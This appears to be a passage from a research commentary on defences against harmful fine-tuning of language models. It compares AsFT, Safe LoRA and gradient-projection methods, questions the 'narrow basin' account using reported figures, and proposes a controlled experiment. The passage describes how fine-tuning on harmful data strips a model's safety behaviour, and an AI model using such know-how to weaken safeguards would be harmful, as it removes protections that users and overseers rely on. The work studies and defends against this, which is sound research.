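Yang and colleagues were motivated by a measurement of how far the weights can move before a model becomes unsafe. Llama-2, Qwen-2 and Gemma-2 tolerated 13, 44 and 67 times as much movement, respectively, along the alignment direction as along a direction obtained by training on harmful data. The researchers picture a narrow basin, where the model stays safe as the weights move along the alignment direction but quickly becomes unsafe as they move to either side.

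On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 10% harmful data and averaged over four tasks, AsFT did better than Safe LoRA on both safety and accuracy.

| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 35.5 | 63.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 14.5 | 62.2 |
| AsFT | 6.9 | 65.6 |

The results support the method more strongly than they support the picture of the basin. The direction that did so much damage came from training on harmful answers, so it was chosen for being harmful. Most orthogonal directions may be harmless. Yang and colleagues' own plot, which follows earlier work, shows that the model remains safe after moderate movement in random directions.

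They also report that harmful updates are almost exactly orthogonal to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. The comparison is puzzling because independent random directions over 7 billion weights should have cosines of about 0.00001, which would make the harmful updates less orthogonal than chance. The published figures leave out harmless updates, which are probably nearly orthogonal too.

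If the alignment direction is a single vector, a cosine of 0.0006 means that nearly all of a harmful update is orthogonal to it. AsFT's penalty would then amount to a general penalty on moving the weights. That would also explain why, in an ablation where Yang and colleagues penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, the model stayed unsafe at every penalty strength. There would have been almost no movement in that direction to penalise. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on all movement, at the same strength, would show whether the alignment direction matters.

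### AsFT and gradient projection compared

AsFT keeps updates along its alignment direction, while safety-gradient projection removes harmful movement along the safety gradient. The two methods can be compatible because these directions differ. The safety loss rises fastest along the safety gradient but, if the basin picture is right, hardly changes along the alignment direction.

Suppose a model has three weights. The first lies along the alignment direction, the second controls refusals, and the third affects neither. The safety gradient is (0, 1, 0), and the fine-tuning step for the task is (1, 1, 3). Gradient projection removes the second entry and leaves (1, 0, 3). A strict version of AsFT keeps only the first entry, leaving (1, 0, 0). Both leave the refusal weight unchanged, but gradient projection keeps 91% of the first-order task progress and strict AsFT keeps 9%. The real AsFT penalizes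 movement in the third weight instead of forbidding it, while gradient projection does neither.

Yang and colleagues tested a variant that is closer to gradient projection. It finds a harmful direction by training on harmful data, then steers fine-tuning away from it. On news classification, this cut unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0% with no loss of accuracy, while the standard version cut them to 3.2%. Avoiding one harmful direction helped, but the model could evidently still become unsafe in other ways.

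The methods differ in how they handle movement backwards along the alignment direction, which undoes the alignment completely if it goes far enough to reach the unaligned model. A projector preserves a vector and its opposite equally well, so AsFT doesn't penalise this movement, and Safe LoRA treats it the same as movement forwards. A rule that checks for conflict with a safety gradient would block it once the safety loss began to rise.

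### How far the negative result reaches

Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments count heavily against filtering finished updates with weight differences. They count less against gradient surgery.

Their filter ignores sign, so it also removes changes that would have made the model safer, which SafeGrad keeps. It also removes far more than SafeGrad does. Filtering out a quarter of the directions removes a quarter of the dimensions in every matrix, while SafeGrad removes one dimension of the whole model at each step.

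The timing of the projection may matter most. Filtering a finished update deletes part of what the model has learned, but projecting during training lets the model learn the same thing another way. Suppose a task requires two weights, $u$ and $v$, to add up to 1, and only $u$ affects safety. Ordinary training from zero ends at $u = v = 0.5$. Resetting $u$ to zero afterwards leaves a sum of 0.5, so the model loses part of the task. If projection holds $u$ at zero from the start, training raises $v$ to 1 and the model learns the whole task.

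This works only when the model can learn the task without changing $u$. If the task requires $u$ to change, projection during training reduces task performance as much as filtering does, however often the method recomputes its gradients. The overlap between useful and harmful updates suggests that some tasks may be like this, likely including defensive security tasks that resemble the refused requests.

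An experiment to settle the matter could reuse Ponkshe and colleagues' models and their mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, but project at every step. It would compare the safety gradient with two controls. The first would subtract a random vector with the same length as the safety gradient's correction, because projecting out a random direction removes almost nothing. The second would use the gradient of ordinary helpful answers of the same length as the refusals. All runs would have to omit SafeGrad's added safety gradient, which could hide the effect of projection. Applying the same safety directions to a finished update would then separate the effect of when the projection happens from the effect of using gradients.

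The three projections should be compared on harmfulness at equal mathematics accuracy, with a check for needless refusals. If projecting with the safety gradient did no better than projecting with the random vector, the negative result would extend to gradient surgery. If it beat the random vector but not the gradient of ordinary answers, projection would be preserving the old model's behaviour in general. Only a clear advantage over both would show that refusals have directions a method can protect separately from the model's other behaviour.
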